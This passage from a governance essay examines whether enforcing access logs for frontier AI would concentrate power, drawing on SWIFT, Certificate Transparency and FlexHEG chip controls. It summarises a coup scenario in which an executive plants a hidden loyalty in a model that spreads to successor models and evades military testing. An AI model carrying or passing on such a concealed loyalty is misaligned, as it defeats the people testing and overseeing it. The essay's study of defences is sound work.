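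| Can refuse | Met for most customers. A government may retaliate, and the courts disagree about when it can. | Met only until the leaders overrule it. | Partly met. Each can refuse alone, but a joint refusal may break competition law. |
| Refusing costs it little | Met for most customers. Not met for a government. | Met for ordinary staff. An employee who refuses the chief executive risks their job. | Mostly met, because the available sanctions are weak. |
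| Those it polices have no exit | Mostly met for a model only one developer has. Not met where a rival's or an open-weight model will do. | Partly met for staff who need the unreleased model. Not met for leaders who can have a private copy. | Not met. A frontier developer can manage without what the others could withhold. |
| Is not itself the party being logged | Met. | Not met. | Met in form, but each developer would be enforcing a rule that also restricts its own leaders. |

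## Would an enforcement veto deepen the concentration of power?

A company strong enough to enforce access logging would itself have power over everyone who uses a frontier model, including governments. Whether that increases or reduces the concentration of power depends mostly on who controls the company.

### The danger the logs address

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how people could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, hacking and political strategy, which they said was far beyond the systems of April 2025. They think the people most likely to use it to seize power are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

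Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and work for them, and those people sometimes refuse. AI that replaces them could remove this check. A head of state might push for military robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal, arguing that he is the commander-in-chief and that a rival country is about to deploy its own.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. It might happen like this:

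1. A chief executive replaces most of his company's researchers with AI systems that follow his orders.
2. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. No human engineer takes part, so nobody can object or report it.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army buys robots that run on a later model. The army's tests find nothing, perhaps because its testers have weaker AI than the company does. The robots behave normally until the executive tells them to seize power.

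Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 this deception was basic and easy to detect, and producing it took a lot of technical work. Forethought expects automated AI research to make such models easier to produce, although methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve too.

Exclusive access to the best model could be dangerous even if the army has no robots. An executive could demand unmonitored use of it because monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk, and a head of state could cite national security. If granted it, either would have far better advice on winning elections, defeating opponents and breaking into computer systems than anyone trying to stop him.

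An access log is most useful against exclusive access. It could also record the executive's order to create a hidden loyalty, if it covered AI systems working for him. It would not reveal a loyalty already in the model.

Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and secure models that lack safeguards, even against senior executives. It also recommends that developers log internal use, compare it with each person's official duties, and share powerful models with several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators from all the major parties. It advises governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to avoid merging frontier development into a single project unless this is needed to reduce other risks.

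Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They are more hopeful about protections that no leader can remove alone, such as technically enforced terms of service. An outside company's veto over unlogged use might be another such protection.

### What the enforcer would gain

Chipmakers, hosts and developers can already refuse service. Enforcing a logging rule would give them four further powers.

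The enforcer would learn who uses frontier AI, because it would need that information to match receipts to sessions. Certificate Transparency (CT) gave Google no comparable private information, because anyone can read the certificate logs. AI access logs would have to be mostly private, so the enforcer would know things that almost nobody else did. If Google enforced logging on Anthropic, for example, it might learn that hundreds of Anthropic's staff had started using an unreleased model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that monitoring of computing could leak trade secrets, and that large stores of such information would attract attackers.

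A logging rule would also give the enforcer an accepted reason to refuse service. Today, a host that cuts off a major customer has to explain itself or look arbitrary. Under the rule, it could cite a missing log entry, even if it had caused the gap by rejecting valid receipts for a few hours during a rival's product launch.

Somebody also has to define compliance by deciding which models count as frontier models, which logs are trustworthy and how detailed a stated purpose must be. An enforcer with its own models could write the definition of a frontier model so that its own fell just outside it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of American rules based on computing power, identifies a similar problem in centralised AI testing, which can become a bottleneck that favours companies with privileged access to the testers. It recommends keeping the testers institutionally separate from commercial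 developers.

Finally, the enforcer could exempt itself or its friends from logging. This is probably the most dangerous of the four powers, because nobody involved has a reason to complain, as a wrongly refused customer would. The people whom the unlogged session might harm won't know that it happened.

### How governments take over chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because businesses save money by using the service that everyone else uses. The companies that build these hubs usually want efficiency or profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to gain power over other countries. It can use the hub for surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut its opponents off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

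A government can do this only if it has physical or legal control over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it use that control.

#### SWIFT

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one competitor, the bank now called Citibank. SWIFT is a cooperative run by representatives of its members. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, its first year of operation, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

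In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator that carries messages without being responsible for them. It resisted government pressure for most of the decade.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's data. SWIFT was based in Belgium but kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the subpoenas especially hard to refuse. The New York Times revealed the secret programme in 2006. Some Europeans objected on civil-liberties grounds, but Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, as long as the United States shared what it learned.

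Governments later used SWIFT to exclude a country. In 2012, under US pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks. SWIFT's chief executive called disconnecting them "extraordinary and unprecedented". When the United States threatened to reimpose restrictions in 2018, the EU opposed the move, but SWIFT cut off major Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

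SWIFT's history is a serious warning for access logging. Its founders created it to avoid depending on a rival, and it had no obvious reason to spy on its members or punish Iran. But its independence from any one bank did not protect it from governments. An AI enforcer could likewise be independent of every developer and still have to obey a secret order.

#### The internet

The United States used its control of the internet differently. Much of the world's traffic passed through American companies and cables, and US intelligence agencies collected a great deal of it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us". But the government rarely forced technology companies to cut other countries off, because it believed an open internet served American interests and because it had few legal tools to make them do so.

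A mandatory logging rule could give US officials the tools they lacked to cut users off from AI. The United States already has authority over Nvidia, the largest cloud hosts and the leading American developers. If the law also required those companies to identify users and disconnect anyone who broke a rule, officials could later change the rule. It might begin by requiring a log entry, and later require an approved purpose or exclude particular organisations.

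Farrell and Newman chose two important networks to test whether their theory was plausible, so their cases do not show how often governments take over hubs. They also note that oil markets have no single point of control that a government could use. Their argument applies to AI only if users can't easily leave the enforcer.

The enforcer would have a lot of power over an ordinary company that depends on the best commercial models, because the company has few alternatives. But an executive with a private copy of such a model might avoid the enforcer altogether. A weak logging rule could therefore concentrate power without restraining the people it was meant to restrain.

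#### Warnings about control of computing

Sastry and colleagues generally favour using control of computing power to govern AI, but they call it a "double-edged sword". They warn that powerful companies might persuade regulators to write rules that suit them and, like Nvidia, that remote kill switches create security risks. They also cite historical evidence that centralised power can suppress dissent, entrench inequality and lead to bad economic decisions. Most of these warnings concern government control over who gets computing power, which is much broader than a rule requiring people to log what they use. The warnings become more relevant if the logging rule expands.

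Two papers from April 2026 repeat these concerns but focus more on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control could help established AI companies suppress academic and open-source research and could be abused by authoritarian governments. It also cites research on countries with little or no AI computing power of their own. These countries would have hardly any influence over an enforcer, even though it could refuse their citizens.

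*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a mechanism belonging to one company or country could reproduce the inequalities it was supposed to reduce. It cites Vipra (2024) on function creep, the tendency of surveillance tools to acquire new uses, and concludes that abuse of hardware controls is "likely rather than speculative". SWIFT fits this pattern well, but Chrome's CT check has kept roughly its original purpose, so calling abuse likely requires evidence of how often such controls expand.

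Abuse also encourages users to leave. Farrell and Newman note that American action against the Chinese company ZTE led China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay in Foreign Affairs, they write that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. An American enforcer that punished foreign users for political reasons would lose some of them to suppliers outside its control. This would limit its power, but it would also remove those users' sessions from the logs.

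### Why the veto might add little power

Chokepoints exist even without a logging rule. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that computing providers already had such power but did not seem to be using it for political purposes, though they might in future. Since then, without needing a logging rule, Microsoft has cut off part of an Israeli military unit's service, and the Pentagon has tried to shut Anthropic out of military work. If companies and governments are going to use these powers anyway, it may be better to have a rule defining when they can.

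A public rule would make it much easier to prove that a host had disconnected a customer on a false pretext. Suppose a host disconnects a university laboratory and claims that the laboratory didn't log its sessions. The laboratory has a receipt for each session, signed by an independent log, and can publish the receipts so that anyone can verify the signatures. The host would then have to show that the receipts didn't match what the laboratory was running. Today the laboratory could complain, but it might have no rule to cite and no way to prove that the host had broken one.

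Receipts don't expose improper exemptions, however, because an exempt user has no receipt to check. A public rule also doesn't prevent secret orders. The US Treasury's access to SWIFT's data remained secret for years, even though SWIFT was a well-known organisation with thousands of members.

A veto over unlogged use is also narrower than most kinds of power over a customer. Someone refused for not logging could regain access by starting to log, whereas Iran's banks could not get back into SWIFT by keeping better records. If the enforcer applied the rule honestly, it could force people to leave a record, but it couldn't choose what they did with AI. This is the best reason to think a veto would add little power, but it holds only if the rule stays narrow.

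*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could prove to other countries how their owners were using them. It concedes that a worldwide system for controlling computing could give some governments a lot of power to abuse. But it argues that a system that only verifies claims gives governments no new way to restrict anyone, because the chips' user would know what they were proving and could refuse. This argument supports access logs more than it supports a veto, because under a veto, someone who refuses to prove that they logged a session loses the use of the model.

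An enforcer without its own frontier model could also be a useful counterweight to those who have one. It could stop a session, but it couldn't use the model to plan a coup. Forethought similarly suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, so that different companies control different parts of the industry. An enforcer could still abuse its veto by demanding money or favours, but power would be more widely shared than if the developer controlled both a dangerous model and the record of its use.

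### One request and three enforcers

Suppose a head of government's office asks a developer for unlogged access to an unreleased model without safeguards. The office cites national security, but three aides plan to ask the model which opposition politicians they could prosecute, in what order, and how to make the prosecutions look unconnected. The scenario is invented, but Forethought describes a head of state who uses exclusive access to AI for similar purposes.

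The developer's chief executive agrees to give the aides an unlogged session because he wants a government contract. The model runs in a data centre where an enforcer can disconnect any machine that lacks a valid receipt. Without an enforcer, the aides would get their session.

#### The enforcer is independent

An independent enforcer has no frontier model and no stake in the developer. It can challenge a government demand in court and tell the public about it. When the aides start their session without a receipt, the enforcer disconnects the machine.

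The aides could log the session with a vague purpose, such as "security analysis", and the enforcer would have to allow it because it checks only whether the entry exists. But the log would show that the office had used a model without safeguards. An auditor or a legislative committee with the right to read the entry could ask why, which would make the session much riskier for the aides.

They could also ask the developer to deliver a copy of the model to a government data centre. If the enforcer has no control over the machines there, it can't stop them from using the model. The developer could still stop them by refusing to deliver the copy, but in this case its chief executive wants to help.

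The enforcer would decide only whether the office can hide its use of the model from its overseers, not which lawful work the office can do. This limit addresses the possible objection that a private company should not have a veto over an elected government, which is similar to a point the Pentagon made about Anthropic. If the enforcer went further and refused a properly logged session, the office could take the signed receipt to court.

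#### The government controls the enforcer

The government could secretly order the enforcer to exempt the office. The enforcer's software would then let the three aides through without a receipt, while still blocking anyone else who lacks one.

The aides get the same unlogged session they would have had without an enforcer, while opposition parties, journalists and companies must still log their use of frontier models. The government can order the enforcer to hand over what it knows about these groups, including how they use AI, or to find a reason to disconnect them.

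Access logging could also falsely reassure legislators, who may stop looking for other evidence if they believe that nobody can use an unreleased model without a record. An employee of the enforcer could reveal the exemption, and a court could overturn it if somebody with the right to sue found out. Another country with authority over the enforcer might also object, although the EU's objection did not stop SWIFT from cutting off Iranian institutions in 2018.

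#### The developer owns the enforcer

If the developer owns the enforcer, the chief executive can grant the exemption himself. The office wants secrecy and he wants the contract, so neither has a reason to reveal it.

The developer could refuse the office's request without an enforcement veto, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, because it already controls the model. Owning the enforcer therefore adds almost nothing to the developer's ability to restrain the government, but it does give the developer a new way to inconvenience rivals that rent its machines.

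The chief executive could also keep a private transcript showing that the head of government's office had planned to prosecute its opponents, and threaten to release it. The office would have avoided public oversight by giving the developer power over the office.

| | Can the enforcer stop the unlogged session? | Who else might stop it? | Compared with having no enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent enforcer | Yes, on machines it controls | The developer, by withholding the model | Better, unless the aides can move the model elsewhere |
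| Enforcer under government order | No | The developer, or a court if somebody reveals the order | Worse. The government can also watch and disconnect its opponents |
| Enforcer owned by the developer | Only if the developer wants to, which it could do anyway | A court or regulator, if somebody reveals the exemption | Slightly worse. The developer gains power over rivals, and the public may trust an empty check |

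#### What decides the result

The most important assumption is that the enforcer can resist when the request comes. Let *p* be the chance that it resists, *B* the benefit of stopping the session, and *H* the extra harm that an enforcer under someone else's control would do. For this one request, the veto is worth having if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

The enforcer has to resist more than half the time if the harm and the benefit are equally large, more than 75% of the time if the harm is three times the benefit, and more than 25% of the time if the harm is a third of the benefit. Nobody knows the real values, but the formula shows why an unreliable enforcer can still be worthwhile if whoever takes control of it gains little.

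An enforcer's chance of refusing also depends on who is asking. It might refuse a junior engineer 99% of the time and a head of government much less often. The veto would then be least reliable against the people who could do the most harm. It could still be worth having against everyone else, since a junior engineer can steal a model or use it to commit crimes. But that would justify the veto much more as a security measure than as a check on concentrated power.

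The result also depends on whether the enforcer can grant an exemption without a public record. The government's order was so useful to the aides because it was secret. If every exemption became public, the government could still force one through, but the opposition would know that the office had used a model without logging it. The aides might consider that as risky as a log entry.

The scenario assumes that the office, the developer and the enforcer are separate enough for one to refuse another. Forethought warns that governments might merge frontier development into a single national project. If the project also owned its data centres, the head of government could have authority over the model, the machines and the staff who kept the log, and no outside company could stop the session.

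## Can the veto be divided or limited?

Certificate Transparency (CT) limits the power of log operators fairly well but barely limits Google's power as an enforcer. A system for enforcing AI access logging would have to limit enforcers more, either by requiring several of them to agree before they block a session or by restricting what each one may do.

### Limits in Certificate Transparency

#### The Google-log rule

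Until 2022, Chrome required each certificate to have a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) from one of Google's own logs and one from another operator. An SCT is only a promise to publish the certificate, so two colluding log operators could sign SCTs for a false certificate and never publish it, and Chrome would still accept it. Few companies ran logs in the early days, so Google required the use of one of its own, as Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*. This gave Google a copy of every certificate that met the rule, according to an earlier post on the Hardenize blog. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) gives the Chrome team's more practical reason, which is that Google wanted logs it could rely on while nobody knew how well enforcement would work across the web.

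The rule made every certificate authority (CA) dependent on Google's logs. When submissions to those logs failed in November 2018, Let's Encrypt went down too, according to a comment in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Security Research*.

Google dropped the rule for certificates issued from April 15, 2022. Those certificates need SCTs from any two log operators. O'Brien attributes the change to more reliable logs, faster ways to respond when a log fails, and SCT auditing, which Chrome introduced in 2021. Auditing checks whether the logs have published the certificates that browsers encounter. Two colluding operators can still hide a certificate, but auditing may expose them once somebody uses it.

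The two-operator rule also protects websites when an operator has an accident or shuts down. In September 2022, DigiCert reported that the databases behind some of its logs had failed beyond recovery. Google announced in DeBlasio's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022) that it would retire those logs in two weeks. Websites could keep certificates with SCTs from the retired logs if another SCT came from a log Google still accepted.

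The rule helps less when several operators can fail for the same reason. The Hardenize post warned that a government could compel all the operators in its country. It also warned that most logs ran the same software, so one serious flaw might compromise several logs at once.

#### The 70-day timeout

A copy of Chrome that has missed its updates doesn't recognise new logs, so it might reject good certificates that rely on them. To avoid this, Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Chrome used to count the 70 days from the date Google built that version of the browser. Since version 94, it has counted them from the date of the list, which it can update separately from the browser (O'Brien, 2021, *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome & Changes to CT Enforcement Window*).

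The timeout protects users of old browsers from false warnings, and it lets new logs come into general use within a predictable time. It doesn't constrain Google, because Google's servers update the list's date every day even when nothing else has changed. But if Google stopped maintaining the list, enforcement would lapse within ten weeks instead of breaking more and more websites.

An AI enforcer couldn't safely copy the browser practice of dropping the logging requirement after 70 days without an update. Someone who kept a browser from updating for that long would gain only the chance to use an unlogged certificate against that browser's user, but an executive could disconnect a data centre, wait 70 days, and then use a model without logging for as long as he liked.

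#### What Google kept

Google still decides which logs count, and its policy treats two operators as distinct only if Chrome's list does. Google staff edit the list on internal servers, and Chrome checks for a new version several times a day. Google also set the terms for accepting a new type of log that engineers had developed. From Chrome 134, SCTs from these logs counted only if the certificate also had at least one SCT from a log of the older type, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*.

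Google also restricts who else may enforce CT with its list. Some app developers had used software that fetched the list and rejected unlogged certificates, and several apps broke badly when Google changed the list. *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* describes how Google is ending this practice. Google has frozen the copy of the list that this software receives and is adding two fake logs whose signing keys anyone can download, so developers can keep old apps working, but without protection from CT. To alert developers it couldn't reach, Google planned a series of deliberate breakages between July and November 2026, each lasting up to four hours. It promised to announce the first but not necessarily the others. Google has a sensible reason, since it needs to update Chrome without breaking other companies' apps, but those companies have no say in the schedule.

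Ristić notes that Apple keeps a separate list of logs, and like Google, Apple can make a certificate nearly useless by rejecting it. Competition between browser makers has given each of them a veto instead of making them share one.

### Requiring several enforcers to agree

AI enforcers could share a veto, so that *k* of the *n* enforcers must agree to block a session. A machine might run only while it held signed permits from at least *n* − *k* + 1 enforcers. With five enforcers and three needed to block, it would need three permits, because three refusals would leave it with only two.

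The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of five enforcers has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others, and that whoever captures them cooperates to block honest users. If one enforcer can block alone, wrongful blocking is possible unless all five stay independent, so the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If three must agree, it is the chance that at least three have fallen under someone else's control:

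10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Requiring more enforcers to agree before blocking a session also lets more unlogged use through. Suppose all five enforcers are honest and each independently has a 90% chance of catching an unlogged session. If three must agree, the session gets through only when at least three miss it, which happens 0.9% of the time. If all five must agree, it gets through whenever any one of them misses it, which happens 41% of the time.

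The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that one government controls all five enforcers.

| Enforcers needed to block | Wrongful blocking possible | Unlogged use missed | Wrongful blocking possible, with a 5% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 13% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.04% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.001% |

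With three of five, for example, the risk in the last column is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. No choice of *k* brings it below 5%, because a government that controls all five can make them all agree. Adding enforcers wouldn't bring it below 5% either. With nine enforcers and five needed to block, the risk from independent captures falls to about 0.09%, but the 5% remains.

The third column is too optimistic because it assumes that every enforcer is honest. A captured enforcer would probably ignore unlogged use by whoever controls it. If each enforcer has a 90% chance of being honest and an honest one has a 90% chance of catching an unlogged session, each blocks it 81% of the time. The three-of-five rule then misses about 5% of unlogged sessions instead of 0.9%.

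So who the enforcers are matters more than how many must agree. If they were five American cloud hosts, one government could send orders to all of them. Enforcers in several countries would be harder to control together, but each country would gain some influence over the others' use of AI.

Five companies can all sign permits, but only the one that owns the data centre can disconnect the machine, and it might ignore the other four. This is one reason to make the chip itself check the permits.

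### Chips under several governments' control

The most detailed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), described in three 2025 papers commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second processor that could monitor everything going in and out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this "guarantee processor" could prove claims about how someone had used the chip. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

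*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a basic arrangement for such a group:

1. A few major states or blocs act as approvers. Chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them.
2. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip without current rules locks down.
3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

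Unanimity prevents one government from writing rules to suit itself, but it lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules are. The expiry date forces everyone to install the latest rules. Without the third step, any approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Even with it, two of the three approvers could refuse an extension until the third gave in. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this, but a government could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones in force in its own data centres.

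A new rule could instead require votes from *k* of the *n* approvers. This would be faster, but a majority could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mostly in one country. The paper predicts that major states will insist on a veto for this reason.

For decisions about individual chips, it suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip working. All of them would have to refuse before the chip stopped, as in the bottom row of the table. That makes wrongful blocking very unlikely, but one friendly government could keep an unlogged data centre running.

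Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would instead give two countries a full veto each. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, explains that either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips at any time. This would make it hard for either country to cheat, but it would also let either one stop honest work. If each independently had a 10% chance of misusing this power, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%, compared with 1% if both had to agree to a halt.

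The essay answers critics who call the plan a "global panopticon" by comparing it with American rules for drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. The comparison is a fair reply to complaints about registering chips but a weaker one to complaints about the off-switch, since no drug regulator can remotely disable the pills already in a pharmacy. The essay also concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. With access logging, a government could likewise create the veto without the limits on it.

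#### Could it be built, and would anyone trust it?

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip could enforce a shared decision. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits, each of which would stop an essential part of the chip's work unless it had recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Several independent parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, so stealing one party's key wouldn't be enough. Licences would last for days, leaving time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or physical storage device. Petrie leaves open who should authorise use and on what grounds.

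*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control over the start of training runs as speculative, its lowest grade of feasibility. Nobody has built a prototype or settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. Shared control would probably be harder to apply to access logging, because a developer starts few large training runs but thousands of sessions.

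Distrust between governments could also prevent an agreement. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), which predates the FlexHEG papers, Vipra objects that if the United States imposed chip controls, other countries couldn't verify that it wasn't also making chips without them or adding secret backdoors. She argues that governments need to trust each other before they can agree, so the chips can't create that trust.

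To address this problem, the FlexHEG papers propose open designs, international inspectors in the factories, and even duplicate processors made by rival blocs, each checking the other's output. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory had secretly compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sampling is therefore useful against a government that needs a huge number of compromised devices, but if a small group needs only 100, the chance of finding one is less than 10%.

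*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports FlexHEG but proposes that regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union and ASEAN, check compliance and handle disputes so that rich countries don't control the whole process. This would give more countries a say, although they would still need to buy the chips from the same few companies.

One of FlexHEG's protections against abuse would seriously weaken access logging. The papers suggest a permanent rule, comparable to a bill of rights, that a small enough cluster of chips can run anything. This would prevent governments from censoring small models everywhere. Depending on the size limit, it could also let an executive run a private copy of a frontier model on a hundred chips without logging.

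### Limits on what an enforcer may do

Even a single enforcer would be less dangerous if it couldn't run the logs, because it couldn't refuse to record a customer's session or write false receipts for companies it favored. If customers could use any two of five independent logs, four would have to fail or refuse before an honest customer couldn't record a session. Somebody other than the enforcer should also choose which logs count. Separating these roles would cost money, since the log operators would need funding from someone with no control over them. It would also slow decisions. Google could retire DigiCert's broken logs quickly partly because it didn't need anyone's permission.

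A narrow veto would let the enforcer check only that a receipt exists and matches the session. The user's software could encrypt the stated purpose so that only auditors could read it, which would prevent the enforcer from refusing a session over its purpose. This sacrifices less protection than it seems to, because machines are bad at judging purposes. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can't determine whether someone searching for software flaws intends to repair them or exploit them. However, an auditor might not read the entry for a dangerous session until weeks later, after the harm was done.

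#### Logging the enforcer

The enforcer should also have to log its own refusals and exemptions, and every time its staff look at customers' records. But it could leave an exemption out of the log, just as an executive could leave out a session.

*International Security Applications* considers a similar problem, in which an approver secretly signs two conflicting sets of rules. It suggests keeping each approver's signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs. If an AI enforcer could grant exemptions only with such a device, a secret exemption would leave a gap in the numbering as soon as the enforcer signed anything else. For example, an auditor who received numbers 41 and 43 would ask to see 42. The paper leaves the details to further research, and the idea works only if machines refuse every exemption that lacks a number.

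Publishing this log would reveal something about who uses which models, and intelligence agencies would object. Publication could wait six months, with a few legislators from different parties seeing the entries immediately. Their access would be essential, because someone might be able to seize power within those six months.

#### Notice, appeals and emergencies

An enforcer can reasonably refuse one unlogged session without warning, since an honest user can log it and try again. Cutting off a whole company is much more serious. The company should get reasons, time to reply and an appeal to an outside body, similar to the public review that the EU's eIDAS law provides for some certificates. But notice also gives guilty customers time to prepare. Unit 8200 had apparently moved its data before Microsoft acted, and a developer with 30 days' warning could copy its models to a data centre beyond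 the enforcer's reach. As a compromise, the enforcer could suspend only the developer's privileged access during the appeal and let it continue serving ordinary customers.

Some users also can't wait for a broken log to recover. A hospital that relies on a model should be able to keep using it during an outage, store the log entries and submit them afterwards. An insider could abuse this exception by unplugging the network and calling it an emergency, so it should cover only public models with their usual safeguards, and only for a day or so. The remaining hard case is when defenders need an unrestricted model to stop a cyberattack that has also taken down the logs. They might have to keep a spare log on site, which auditors would inspect after every use.

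#### Expiry dates and the law

Chrome lifts its restriction when its list is out of date, whereas a chip loses permission to run when its licence expires. Expiring licences are much better at stopping an insider who disconnects a machine, but they also give the issuer power over everyone who needs a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests restricting a chip's capabilities after a missed check-in instead of shutting it down immediately. This would reduce the damage from a mistake, though a slowed chip could still answer a few people's questions.

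A legislature could also make the enforcer's authority expire, for example every three years, unless legislators vote to renew it. Regular votes would give critics a chance to show that the veto had expanded beyond logging. But a head of government with a loyal majority could let the authority lapse when he wanted unlogged access. The law could make this harder by allowing a large minority of legislators to extend the existing rules for a year.

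Most of these limits would need to be written into law, because a company that adopts them voluntarily can drop them. A law could forbid secret exemptions, name a court to hear appeals, and let several enforcers refuse service together without breaking competition law. *International Security Applications* suggests that countries could even put protections against abuse in their constitutions. However, a law that governs how an enforcer acts also gives the government more control over that enforcer, and a later legislature could widen the veto.

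The same paper discusses a "ratchet", under which rules can become more permissive but never stricter. In a logging law, this would stop officials from gradually adding new reasons to refuse service, but it would also stop them from closing a loophole found after the law passed. A less rigid version would let an ordinary majority narrow the veto but require two-thirds to widen it, so a governing party would usually need some of its opponents' votes to give the enforcer more power.
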